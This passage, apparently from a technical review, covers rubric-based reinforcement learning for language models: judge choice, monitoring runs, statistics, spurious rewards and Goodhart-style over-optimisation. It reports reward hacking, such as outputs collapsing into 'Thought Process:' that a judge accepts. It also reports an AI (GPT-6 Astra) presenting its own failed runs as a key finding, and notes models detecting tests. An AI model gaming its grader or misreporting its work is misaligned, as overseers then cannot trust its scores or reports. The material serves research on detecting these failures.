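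Several comparisons suggest that a good rubric lets developers use a smaller judge. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with judges of different sizes. Policies trained with rubrics scored between 25.0% and 27.9%, compared with 22.0% to 25.4% for those trained on single marks. The rubric helped most with the smallest judge, which had seven billion parameters, raising the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. It made almost no difference with the 14-billion-parameter judge. In *QUBRIC*, a 32-billion-parameter judge did about as well as a 235-billion-parameter judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude judge favoured long responses, and the policy trained with it reached the maximum length more often.

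A judge may not need to generate text to provide a useful reward. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same policy with GRPO under five judges, changing only the judge. One was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote a yes or no for each criterion. The other four used a linear classifier attached to a frozen model to give the verdicts without generating text. With GPT-4o as the final grader, the policy trained on written verdicts scored 0.594, and those trained with classifiers on models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.562, 0.643, 0.588 and 0.506, respectively. Each score is uncertain by about 0.07 either way, so the ranking means little. The results show no sign that larger models made better judges, and the classifiers were at least competitive with written verdicts while needing less compute.

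### What developers have disclosed

For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek no longer trains separate reward models on human preferences. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on the V4 models, the company instead prepares training data with rubrics and has the policy itself grade the answers. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's grading along with its answers. The report describes the scoring as highly robust and says the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the policy can apply its own reasoning to new cases.

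Using the policy as its own judge removes the need for a second large model, and the judge improves as the policy does. But because the two share weights, the same medical misinformation could lead the policy to give a wrong answer and the judge to approve it. Goel and colleagues also used a model to grade its own kind of work, but they froze the judge, so scores from step 10 and step 100 were comparable. When the judge changes during training, a rising score could mean better answers or more lenient grading, and the developer needs a fixed grader to tell which.

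DeepSeek uses these rewards to train specialist models for different subjects with GRPO. It then trains the final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of these specialists on responses the final model writes itself. This second stage replaced one in which a single model trained on a mixture of rewards. The rubric scores therefore seem to influence the final model only through the specialists, and it learns their flaws as well as their skills.

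*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot, another Chinese developer, combines text and images in its model's reinforcement learning. According to a published summary of the paper, Moonshot organises this training by ability, such as knowledge, reasoning or coding, and uses a generative reward model (a judge that produces its assessment as text) for both kinds of input.

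## Reading progress during a run

At every training step, the developer gets a score, usually the average reward of that step's responses. This score nearly always rises because every update pushes towards higher reward. To tell whether the advice about the toddler's fever is improving, the developer needs a second measurement, made the same way throughout the run, and an idea of how much its result can vary by chance.

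### The routine

Before training starts, the developer should choose a few hundred held-out prompts, a reference grader that does not supply the reward, and the settings for sampling responses, and keep them fixed throughout the run. Every 50 steps, say, the developer samples responses to these prompts from the current checkpoint, scores them with the reference grader, and plots the average beside the training score. The first point on the plot is the starting model's average score, measured the same way.

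The settings include the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word), the length limit, the prompt template and the time allowed. Lambert gives examples of how much such details matter. A mismatched format can drop a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. Allowing three to five times as long per task raised GPT-5.2's results on one coding benchmark by 6 to 15 points. Bugs in the software that ran Kimi K2 kept its rate of successful tool calls below 20%, and fixing the bugs raised the rate to 99.9% with the same weights. If any of these details changes at step 200, the plot will jump for a reason unrelated to training.

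Companies sometimes update a grader without changing its name, so the developer should use a dated version or a model with downloadable weights. If the grader has to change, the new one can rescore the old responses, provided the developer saved their full text. An unchanged grader can also become less accurate as the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, cites a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The developer should therefore have experts check some late responses as well as the early ones.

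It also helps to have the training grader score the held-out answers, because the average reward in a training step depends partly on which prompts that step drew. When both graders score the same answers, a widening gap between their scores has to come from differences in how they grade, not from differences in the prompts.

The developer should also read some of the answers at each checkpoint: a random sample, the highest-scoring few, and those on which the two graders disagree most. Some failures are obvious to any reader. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of outputs had turned into the words "Thought Process:", which the LLM judge accepted. Rarer faults require a larger sample. If 5% of answers give a wrong dose of medicine, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one such answer, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. A program can track the average length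 of the answers and the share that are empty or cut off.

### How large a change has to be

Suppose the developer uses 300 prompts, and the individual prompts' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error, which is how far the average score would typically move with a different draw of prompts and responses, is 0.25/√300 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points out of 100.

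Now suppose the reference score rises by 2 points between two checkpoints. If s is the standard deviation, n the number of prompts and ρ the correlation between the two checkpoints' scores on the same prompt, the standard error of the difference is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

Both checkpoints answered the same prompts, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so their scores are correlated. If the developer ignores this and treats the two sets of scores as independent (ρ = 0), the standard error is 2.0 points. The gain is then 1.0 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 16% of the time. With ρ at 0.7, the standard error falls to 1.1 points and the same gain is 1.8 standard errors, which chance would produce about 4% of the time. The developer can calculate the paired standard error from the existing scores by subtracting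 one checkpoint's score from the other's for each prompt and finding the standard error of the differences.

Even with pairing, 300 prompts are rather few for changes of this size. A 2-point gain equals two standard errors with 375 paired prompts, or with 1,250 if the developer ignores the pairing. If a policy has truly improved by 2 points, its measured gain will reach two standard errors only half the time with 375 paired prompts. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 750.

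Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces noise. Four answers per prompt would halve the paired standard error to 0.6 points if, apart from the average gain, the checkpoints' scores on each prompt differed only because of random sampling. Lambert reports that averaging ten runs moved one noisy coding benchmark into the most stable group. But extra answers can't make up for a narrow choice of prompts.

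Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint adds another error. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.87 standard errors too high on average, or 2.7 points, which is more than the gain in the example. Scoring every checkpoint on the same prompts reduces this excess, because an easy set of questions raises all the scores equally. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the excess is about 1.5 points.

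The same arithmetic applies to the weak-judge run in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, where the HealthBench score fell by about 1.5 points after step 200. If the 1,000 conversations had the same standard deviation and correlation as in the example, the drop would be about 2.5 standard errors. But the score at step 200 was the highest of ten readings, and luck could account for up to about 0.7 points of such a peak, so the fall was probably real but smaller than it looks. A decline that continues over several checkpoints is better evidence than any single comparison, though it doesn't settle whether to stop the run.

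### Variation between training runs

These standard errors only measure how precisely the developer knows the quality of one finished checkpoint. A second run of the same recipe would draw the prompts in a different order and sample different responses, so it might produce a better or worse checkpoint. Developers test this by changing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Adding test prompts doesn't reduce this variation. If each recipe's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, a comparison of two recipes with one run each has a standard error of 2.8 points, even if the developer measures both checkpoints perfectly.

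Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained one checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open model, 16 times on saved responses with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on a set of synthetic maths problems was 13.5% before training. The best run ended at 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, nearly all of it from that run. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. A developer who ran only the best seed would have concluded that the training worked very well.

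Random rewards probably exaggerate the spread between seeds, but runs with an ordinary judge can differ as much. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which five of ten seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. At that rate, a developer who ran one seed would miss the problem half the time, and one who ran three would miss it one time in eight.

### What a rising score supports

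Suppose the reference score has risen in more than one run, by more than chance would explain. The table lists the conclusions a developer might draw, from weakest to strongest.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs changed | Answers to the same prompts before and after training, with identical settings | A change in the settings or software |
| This grader scores them higher | A rise on held-out prompts well beyond its standard error | Chance, or the choice of the best checkpoint |
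| Independent graders agree | The same rise from graders that make different mistakes | Length, or another feature that all the graders favour |
| Quality rose | Blind comparison by experts, or better results in use, at similar length and in similar format | Format, or test questions the model had already seen (contamination) |
| The skill transfers | Gains on different kinds of task, with scoring that treats both models alike | Format or contamination |
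| The reward caused the gain | Control runs that differ only in the reward, with several seeds | Training drew out an ability the model already had |

A developer can choose a checkpoint for release knowing that quality rose, without knowing why. Deciding whether better rubrics are worth paying for also requires knowing what the reward contributed to the improvement.

### One run, several instruments

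Whether a run appears to be making progress depends on what the score measures. In a small experiment, a researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open model, on 100 school maths problems. The prompt asked the model to put its final answer between two tags. When the reward counted only the tags, the training score improved as the share of responses that used them rose from 44% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%.

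The researcher then trained three more copies of the model, each with a different program for finding the answer in the text, and measured the results in two ways. The first used an LLM judge to read the model's most probable answer. The second used a program to read the last number in answers sampled at random, as in training.

| Answer that earned the reward | Accuracy, most probable answer | Accuracy, sampled answers |
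|---|---|---|
| No training | 46% | 27% |
| Correct number anywhere in the text | 46% | 34% |
| Last number in the text | 32% | 33% |
| Number between the tags | 48% | 28% |

The policy trained on the last number lost 14 points by one measure and gained 6 by the other. The 14-point loss is seven problems out of 50, or about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets of results as independent. The researcher also ran each version only once, so another seed could easily change the ranking.

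In the run that rewarded numbers between the tags, gains from format can be separated from gains in accuracy. The training metric rose from 10% to 27%, while the share of responses with tags rose from 42% to 89%. Among responses with tags, the share with the right answer rose only from 24% to 30%. If that share had stayed at 24%, the extra tags would still have raised the metric to 21%, so about two thirds of the gain came from format.

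An LLM judge has no fixed rule for finding an answer, but it may still detect warning signs more readily when they are listed under a heading. To check for this, the developer can have a model rewrite the answers from before and after training in the same style, then score them again. Gupta and Joshi report a similar check on a grader that scores individual reasoning steps, in which 43% of the reward gain disappeared when the responses were rephrased.

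### Agreement between graders

A training score can rise while the model learns the wrong thing. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced part of an answer key with the wrong answers a model gave most often. When a Llama model was trained on maths problems, its training reward followed nearly the same curve however many answers had been corrupted, because the model was learning to match the wrong answers too. Gupta and Joshi summarise another experiment, in which unit tests that let bad code through raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20.

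A second grader will not necessarily catch such problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading LLM judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones. If m judges have errors with an average correlation c, they are worth roughly

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent judges, so nine judges worth two implies a correlation of about 0.44. A tenth judge of the same kind would add almost nothing.

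Length is usually the first thing to rule out. The developer can compare only pairs of answers of similar length, or ask people which answer they would rather receive and let them decide how much the extra reading matters.

### Grading by hand

Models with similar automatic scores can still differ in the quality of their work. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics or planning research, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on these tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tied on the index. None of the six models tested reached the standard on any task.

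The index had matched task scores better a month earlier. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65% on the tasks. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics and trailed by three points in software engineering. A developer who averages several scores into one curve can miss the same kind of trade-off between checkpoints.

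Epoch's graders also caught a serious mistake in one task. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a text-length limit that was too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

The weakness of hand grading is its small sample. The October round covered 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then probably be real, but it could plausibly be anywhere from a few points to over 30. Hand grading is too slow for every checkpoint in a training run, but a developer could use it to compare the starting model with the one it means to keep. The graders should not know which model is which.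 Even then, their verdict can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested.

### Transfer to other tasks

Developers often test a policy trained on mathematics with general knowledge questions, and treat a gain there as a sign that the skill has transferred. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) checked how much of that gain comes from format by generating answers from released models before and after reinforcement learning, then scoring the same text in two ways. On 500 school science questions, the gain was 30.6 points when the scoring program read only answers inside a box, a formatting command common in mathematics, but 9.8 points when the program also read answers stated in ordinary sentences.

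The average gain across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 when Lyu used one program to read both models' answers in the same way. The models had mostly answered in sentences before training and put their answers in the box afterwards. Format accounted for 82% of the gain by this measure, and for 77% when language models read the answers without seeing the key or knowing which model had written them. It accounted for almost none of the gain in a larger pair trained with another recipe. Anyone with saved responses can check for this effect without further training.

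Even a real gain in correct answers may not reflect a skill that carries over to other problems. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on two kinds of puzzle with a single best solution: scheduling activities and finding the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers. Scores improved, but often because training reinforced superficial shortcuts instead of new ways of reasoning. To test whether a policy trained on fever questions has learned to recognise emergencies, a developer could ask it about chest pain in adults and score the answers with a grader and rubric not used in training.

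### Gains from random rewards

A policy can improve under a reward that contains no information, so the hardest conclusion to support is that the reward caused the gain. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the gains they first reported.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
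|---|---|
| The correct answer | 28.8 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.6 |
| Nothing (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 16.4 |

In the revised paper, rewarding correct answers produced a gain of 29.1 points, and random rewards achieved almost three quarters of that. This is odd because a random reward is as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it, so without other effects the updates should cancel out on average.

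Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a probability of 0.85, the maximum would be 1.02, so the limit never restricts the increase, because no probability can exceed 1. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. For example, the Qwen model often wrote code while reasoning, without running it, and the share of responses containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

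*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes this explanation. They calculate that the limit is too weak to teach the model anything directly, although it makes the model's outputs less varied. They found gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, another Qwen model. Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a fairly accurate model, because it produces few wrong answers for them to reinforce. They also cite researchers who found no consistent gain from random rewards, and sometimes a loss.

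Contamination explains much of the Qwen result. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for a Llama model. On a benchmark published after Qwen's release, it completed none. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on new, randomly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved its performance, but random rewards did not reliably improve it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network where training with spurious rewards switches the Qwen model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

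The starting scores were also too low. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat template greatly lowered the untrained Qwen model's scores, so part of its apparent gain only made up for a poor prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower starting scores than the same models got in official or standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly measured.

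Contamination and poor baselines don't explain every gain from random rewards. Mao and colleagues observed gains on newly generated problems, which no model could have memorised. They also trained an OLMo checkpoint on prompts whose questions were random strings. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The strings contained no mathematics to learn, so training must have drawn out an ability the model already had. These figures come from the best runs, and the typical gain was much smaller.

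Correct rewards may work partly in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that showing Qwen2.5-Math-7B one worked example in the prompt, without any training, raised its MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on that example improved the score more, though much of that gain also came from fixing the format. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) finds that trained models solve more problems than the untrained ones on the first attempt, but fewer when each gets enough attempts at a problem.

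For example, suppose an untrained model has a 30% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, and training makes it certain to solve six of them and unable to solve the other four. Its score on a single attempt doubles from 30% to 60%. With 16 attempts, however, the untrained model solves almost all ten problems, while the trained one still solves six. The gain is real for a user who asks only once, but the model has not learned to solve anything new.

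For the fever policy, a developer can test what the reward contributed by shuffling the judge's scores among the answers to each prompt. The updates are then about as large as before but carry no information about which answers the judge preferred. If the real scores raise the reference score by 5 points and the shuffled ones raise it by 3, the judge's preferences account for about 2 points, and the developer will need several seeds of each to distinguish that difference from chance. The developer should also test the starting model with a good prompt and a worked example, since training is worthwhile only if it beats that result.

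## Why optimising a score can lower what it measures

In some runs, the reference score rises with the training score for a while and then falls, as the HealthBench score did after step 200 of Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge run. Training keeps favouring answers that the grader scores higher, so at some point higher scores from the grader must stop corresponding to better answers.

### Four mechanisms

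*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate in the same run.

In the regressional mechanism, picking the highest-scoring answer selects for scoring error as well as quality. If the judge mistakenly scores one fever answer too high, that answer is more likely to rank first. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

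In the extremal mechanism, training pushes answers outside the range where score and quality were correlated. Among answers about fever that are 50 to 300 words long, the longer ones may well be more useful. A grader that has learned this pattern may also give a higher score to a 2,000-word answer, which a worried parent won't finish. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal errors to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal errors as harder to anticipate because they appear only once optimisation is strong.

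In the causal mechanism, optimisation changes a feature that accompanies quality but does not produce it. Good legal answers often cite many authorities because their writers have done the research, but adding citations to a wrong answer doesn't correct it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which a model learned to cite more, use more legal jargon and write 86 more words per answer. The model's accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points.

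In the adversarial mechanism, the policy exploits the grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robot hand that was being trained to grasp a ball but learned only to appear to grasp it. Training reinforces whatever fools the grader, so the policy doesn't need goals of its own, though the agent Manheim and Garrabrant describe has them.

### Selecting for error

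Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. If Q is quality, E is the error, S = Q + E is the score and the error averages zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \bar q + (s-\bar q)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)},$$

where q̄ is the average quality. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 3 points above average is, on average, only 1.5 points better than average. If the error had a quarter of the variance of quality, the response would be 2.4 points better.

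Selecting from more responses still improves quality on average. When quality and scoring error have equal variances, the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores about 2.5 points above average, and its quality is about 1.25 points above average. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3 points, so quality still improves by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that this kind of error cannot by itself explain a fall in quality.

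In this example, the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.71 over all responses to about 0.30 among the top 1%. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign because quality keeps rising even as the correlation approaches zero. A weak correlation among a policy's highest-scoring answers therefore does not by itself show that training is doing harm.

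### Rare but very large errors

These results depend on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is light-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a given size falls at least as fast as some exponential as that size grows, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if the chance falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose quality is still normally distributed, but the chance of an error larger than t points falls in proportion to 1/t³. Responses that score more than 10 points above average are then only about 0.3 points better than average, compared with about 5 points when the error is normal. Those that score more than 30 points above average are only about 0.1 points better. Nearly all the extreme scores belong to ordinary responses with huge errors, because quality 10 standard deviations above average almost never occurs, while a 10-point error is just uncommon.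 Hard selection therefore loses the gain that mild selection had achieved.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both results in general form. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets quality grow without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score while its quality stays at the starting level and its KL divergence is close to zero. In the example, errors above 1,000 points occur in about one in a billion responses. A policy that produced them once in a thousand responses would raise its average score by more than a point, at a KL divergence of only about 0.013, and the other 99.9% of its responses would be unchanged.

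El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality over all candidates, it can be counterproductive to select a share smaller than

$$\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}.$$

If the correlation between the score and what it measures is 0.9, selecting safely means keeping about half the candidates. At 0.99, it means keeping about 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

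Heavy tails are probably not the usual problem with language-model graders. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that would earn extreme rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. A rubric score between 0 and 1 cannot contain an unlimited error.

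But even with a bounded score, quality can rise and then fall as optimisation increases. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Two are common, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.6 and scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third has a quality of 0.4 and a score of 0.64, but the starting model produces it only 2% of the time. A single random response has an average quality of 0.74. Taking the highest-scoring of four raises this to 0.84, because the 0.9 response usually has the highest score among them. Taking the highest-scoring of 100 lowers it to 0.47, because the 100 responses probably include the rare one.

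In this example, the size of the error depends on the response. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence between error and quality also explains the falls that Gao and colleagues observed. Their example is a grader that is exact on very good and very bad responses but noisy on middling ones. With enough noise, the highest scores all go to middling responses, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a worse case, where low-quality responses tend to have the largest errors. The average quality of the selected responses then falls towards its minimum, and surprisingly it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

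Scoring errors matter most among the highest-quality responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Chasing the Tail* that if a score reverses the order of the top half of the quality range, hard optimisation ends at a response of median quality, no better on average than a random one, whereas it still ends at the best response if only the bottom half is reversed. This may be one reason why graders that agree with experts about equally often can lead to very different training results.

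### The laws of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of over-optimisation in language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with six billion parameters to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised responses against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score as the reference.

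They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the one with the highest training score is kept, with no change to the policy's weights. The other method was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization. The results fitted two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a-b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

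R is the gain in the average reference score over the starting policy, in standard deviations of that score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy π and the starting policy π₀, and log is the natural logarithm. The constants a and b are fitted separately for each grader and method. Quality rises faster when a is larger, and losses build up sooner when b is larger.

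For best-of-n sampling, the team calculated the KL divergence as log n − (n−1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound. The true divergence is lower when the policy often repeats responses, and zero when it always gives the same one.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.35. Its last column gives the average highest score among n responses, in standard deviations above the mean, assuming training scores are normally distributed.

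| Responses sampled (n) | Distance d | Gain in quality R | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 0.71 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.64 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.36 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | −0.01 | 3.85 |

Quality peaks near n = 20, loses half its gain by n = 1,000 and is back at its starting level by about n = 10,000. A developer could not detect this decline from the last column.

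Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar result, so a KL limit that works for one method is a poor guide to the right limit for the other.

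Larger graders had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. Graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the b term to extremal errors. They attribute the gap between early gains in the training score and early gains in the reference score to regressional errors. They did not expect adversarial errors because their models were too weak to manipulate a grader, and they warn that the formulas may fail for models that can.

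On a single prompt, the reference score can fall and then rise as more responses are sampled. For the test question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest training score out of ten was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a much higher training score and a much lower reference score. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the reference model scored it above the sponge. So the reference model has faults of its own, and the laws don't measure the gap between its scores and what people want.

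### What later work has confirmed and limited

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in DPO and two related methods, for models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a grader has learned from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from its start, the achievable gain grows roughly as

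$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The K part matches the early rise in Gao's laws, where quality grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The M part sets a ceiling, because a grader can guide selection only as far as its data allow. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing K in proportion to log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M. By the formula alone, this would justify about twice the KL divergence and raise the ceiling by about 40%, a modest gain for 500 times as much data.

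They tested the rule with a reference model of 70 billion parameters and graders of 0.6 to 4 billion. The rule fitted well, though for the smallest grader a formula based on log M did about equally well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992). They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

Some grading errors help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a policy can put so much probability on mediocre responses early in training that progress stalls for a very long time, even when every score is correct. In the paper's model, the policy can reach high quality much sooner if the grader wrongly gives a mediocre response a low score.

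### A geometric account and a stopping rule

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain the turning point geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A hypothetical version of the fever policy that can give only three answers illustrates their explanation.

| Answer | Quality | Training score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 |
| Long and vague | 0.6 | 1.0 |

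Every possible policy is then a point in a triangle. A policy at a corner always gives the same answer, and the policy at the centre gives all three equally often. Quality and training score each rise fastest in some direction across the triangle.

At the centre of the triangle, where the policy starts, average quality is 0.53. The fastest way to raise the training score is to move probability from the useless answer to the other two, with twice as much going to the vague answer as to the careful one. This also raises average quality, which reaches 0.78 when the useless answer has no probability left. The policy is now on an edge of the triangle and can raise the score further only by replacing careful answers with vague ones. Doing so raises the average score from 0.91 to 1.0 but lowers average quality to 0.6.

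In tasks with many steps, the triangle becomes a shape with many more dimensions, and each point represents how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The path bends whenever it hits a boundary. Each bend turns it further from the direction of the training reward, so the training score rises more slowly per unit of distance and true quality becomes more likely to fall.

This leads to a rule for when to stop. Suppose the directions of the training reward and the true reward differ by at most an angle θ. If a step makes an angle φ with the training reward, its angle with the true reward is at most φ + θ. The step is safe as long as this sum is below 90°, which is the same as cos φ being greater than sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop at the first step for which

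$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert.$$

J(πᵢ) is the expected training reward of the policy at step i, and ηᵢ is the policy's position in the shape. ‖R‖ is the length of the training-reward vector after removing any part that no policy can affect. In the triangle, θ is about 34° and ‖R‖ is 0.75, so the threshold is 0.42. The score rises by 0.75 per unit of distance as the policy moves toward the edge, but by only 0.14 as it moves along the edge. The rule therefore stops the policy at the edge, where quality peaks.

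The guarantee assumes that θ is an upper bound on the angle. A developer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 10° would calculate a threshold of 0.13 and continue to the vague answer. In the worst case, an underestimate gives no protection. An overestimate is safe but can stop optimisation too early, because the rule stops as soon as any candidate for the true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual true reward would still be rising.

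Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees. True reward fell at some point in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule and in none with it. But stopping early meant missing out on between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

For a language model, nobody can compute the full shape, and θ is unknown. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expensive measurements of true reward, such as expert judgement. A developer with enough expert judgements to do that could also use them to compare checkpoints directly, so the account is probably more useful for explaining over-optimisation than for deciding when to stop a run.

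The case for stopping short of full optimisation may become stronger as models improve. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective causes a catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

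## What over-optimisation looked like in experiments and in a released product

Gao and colleagues could see only that one overall score rose while another fell. With a rubric, each point of reward is tied to a specific criterion, so a second grader can check whether the response earned it. Mahmoud and colleagues did this in four main runs, using their weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and their strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in both medicine and science. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in the reward. Any gap between the training score and the panel's score therefore came from differences in grading.

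### Credit for things that are not there

Every 25 steps, the team compared the new checkpoint's answers to 300 test prompts with the previous checkpoint's answers, and listed the criteria that the training judge had started to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

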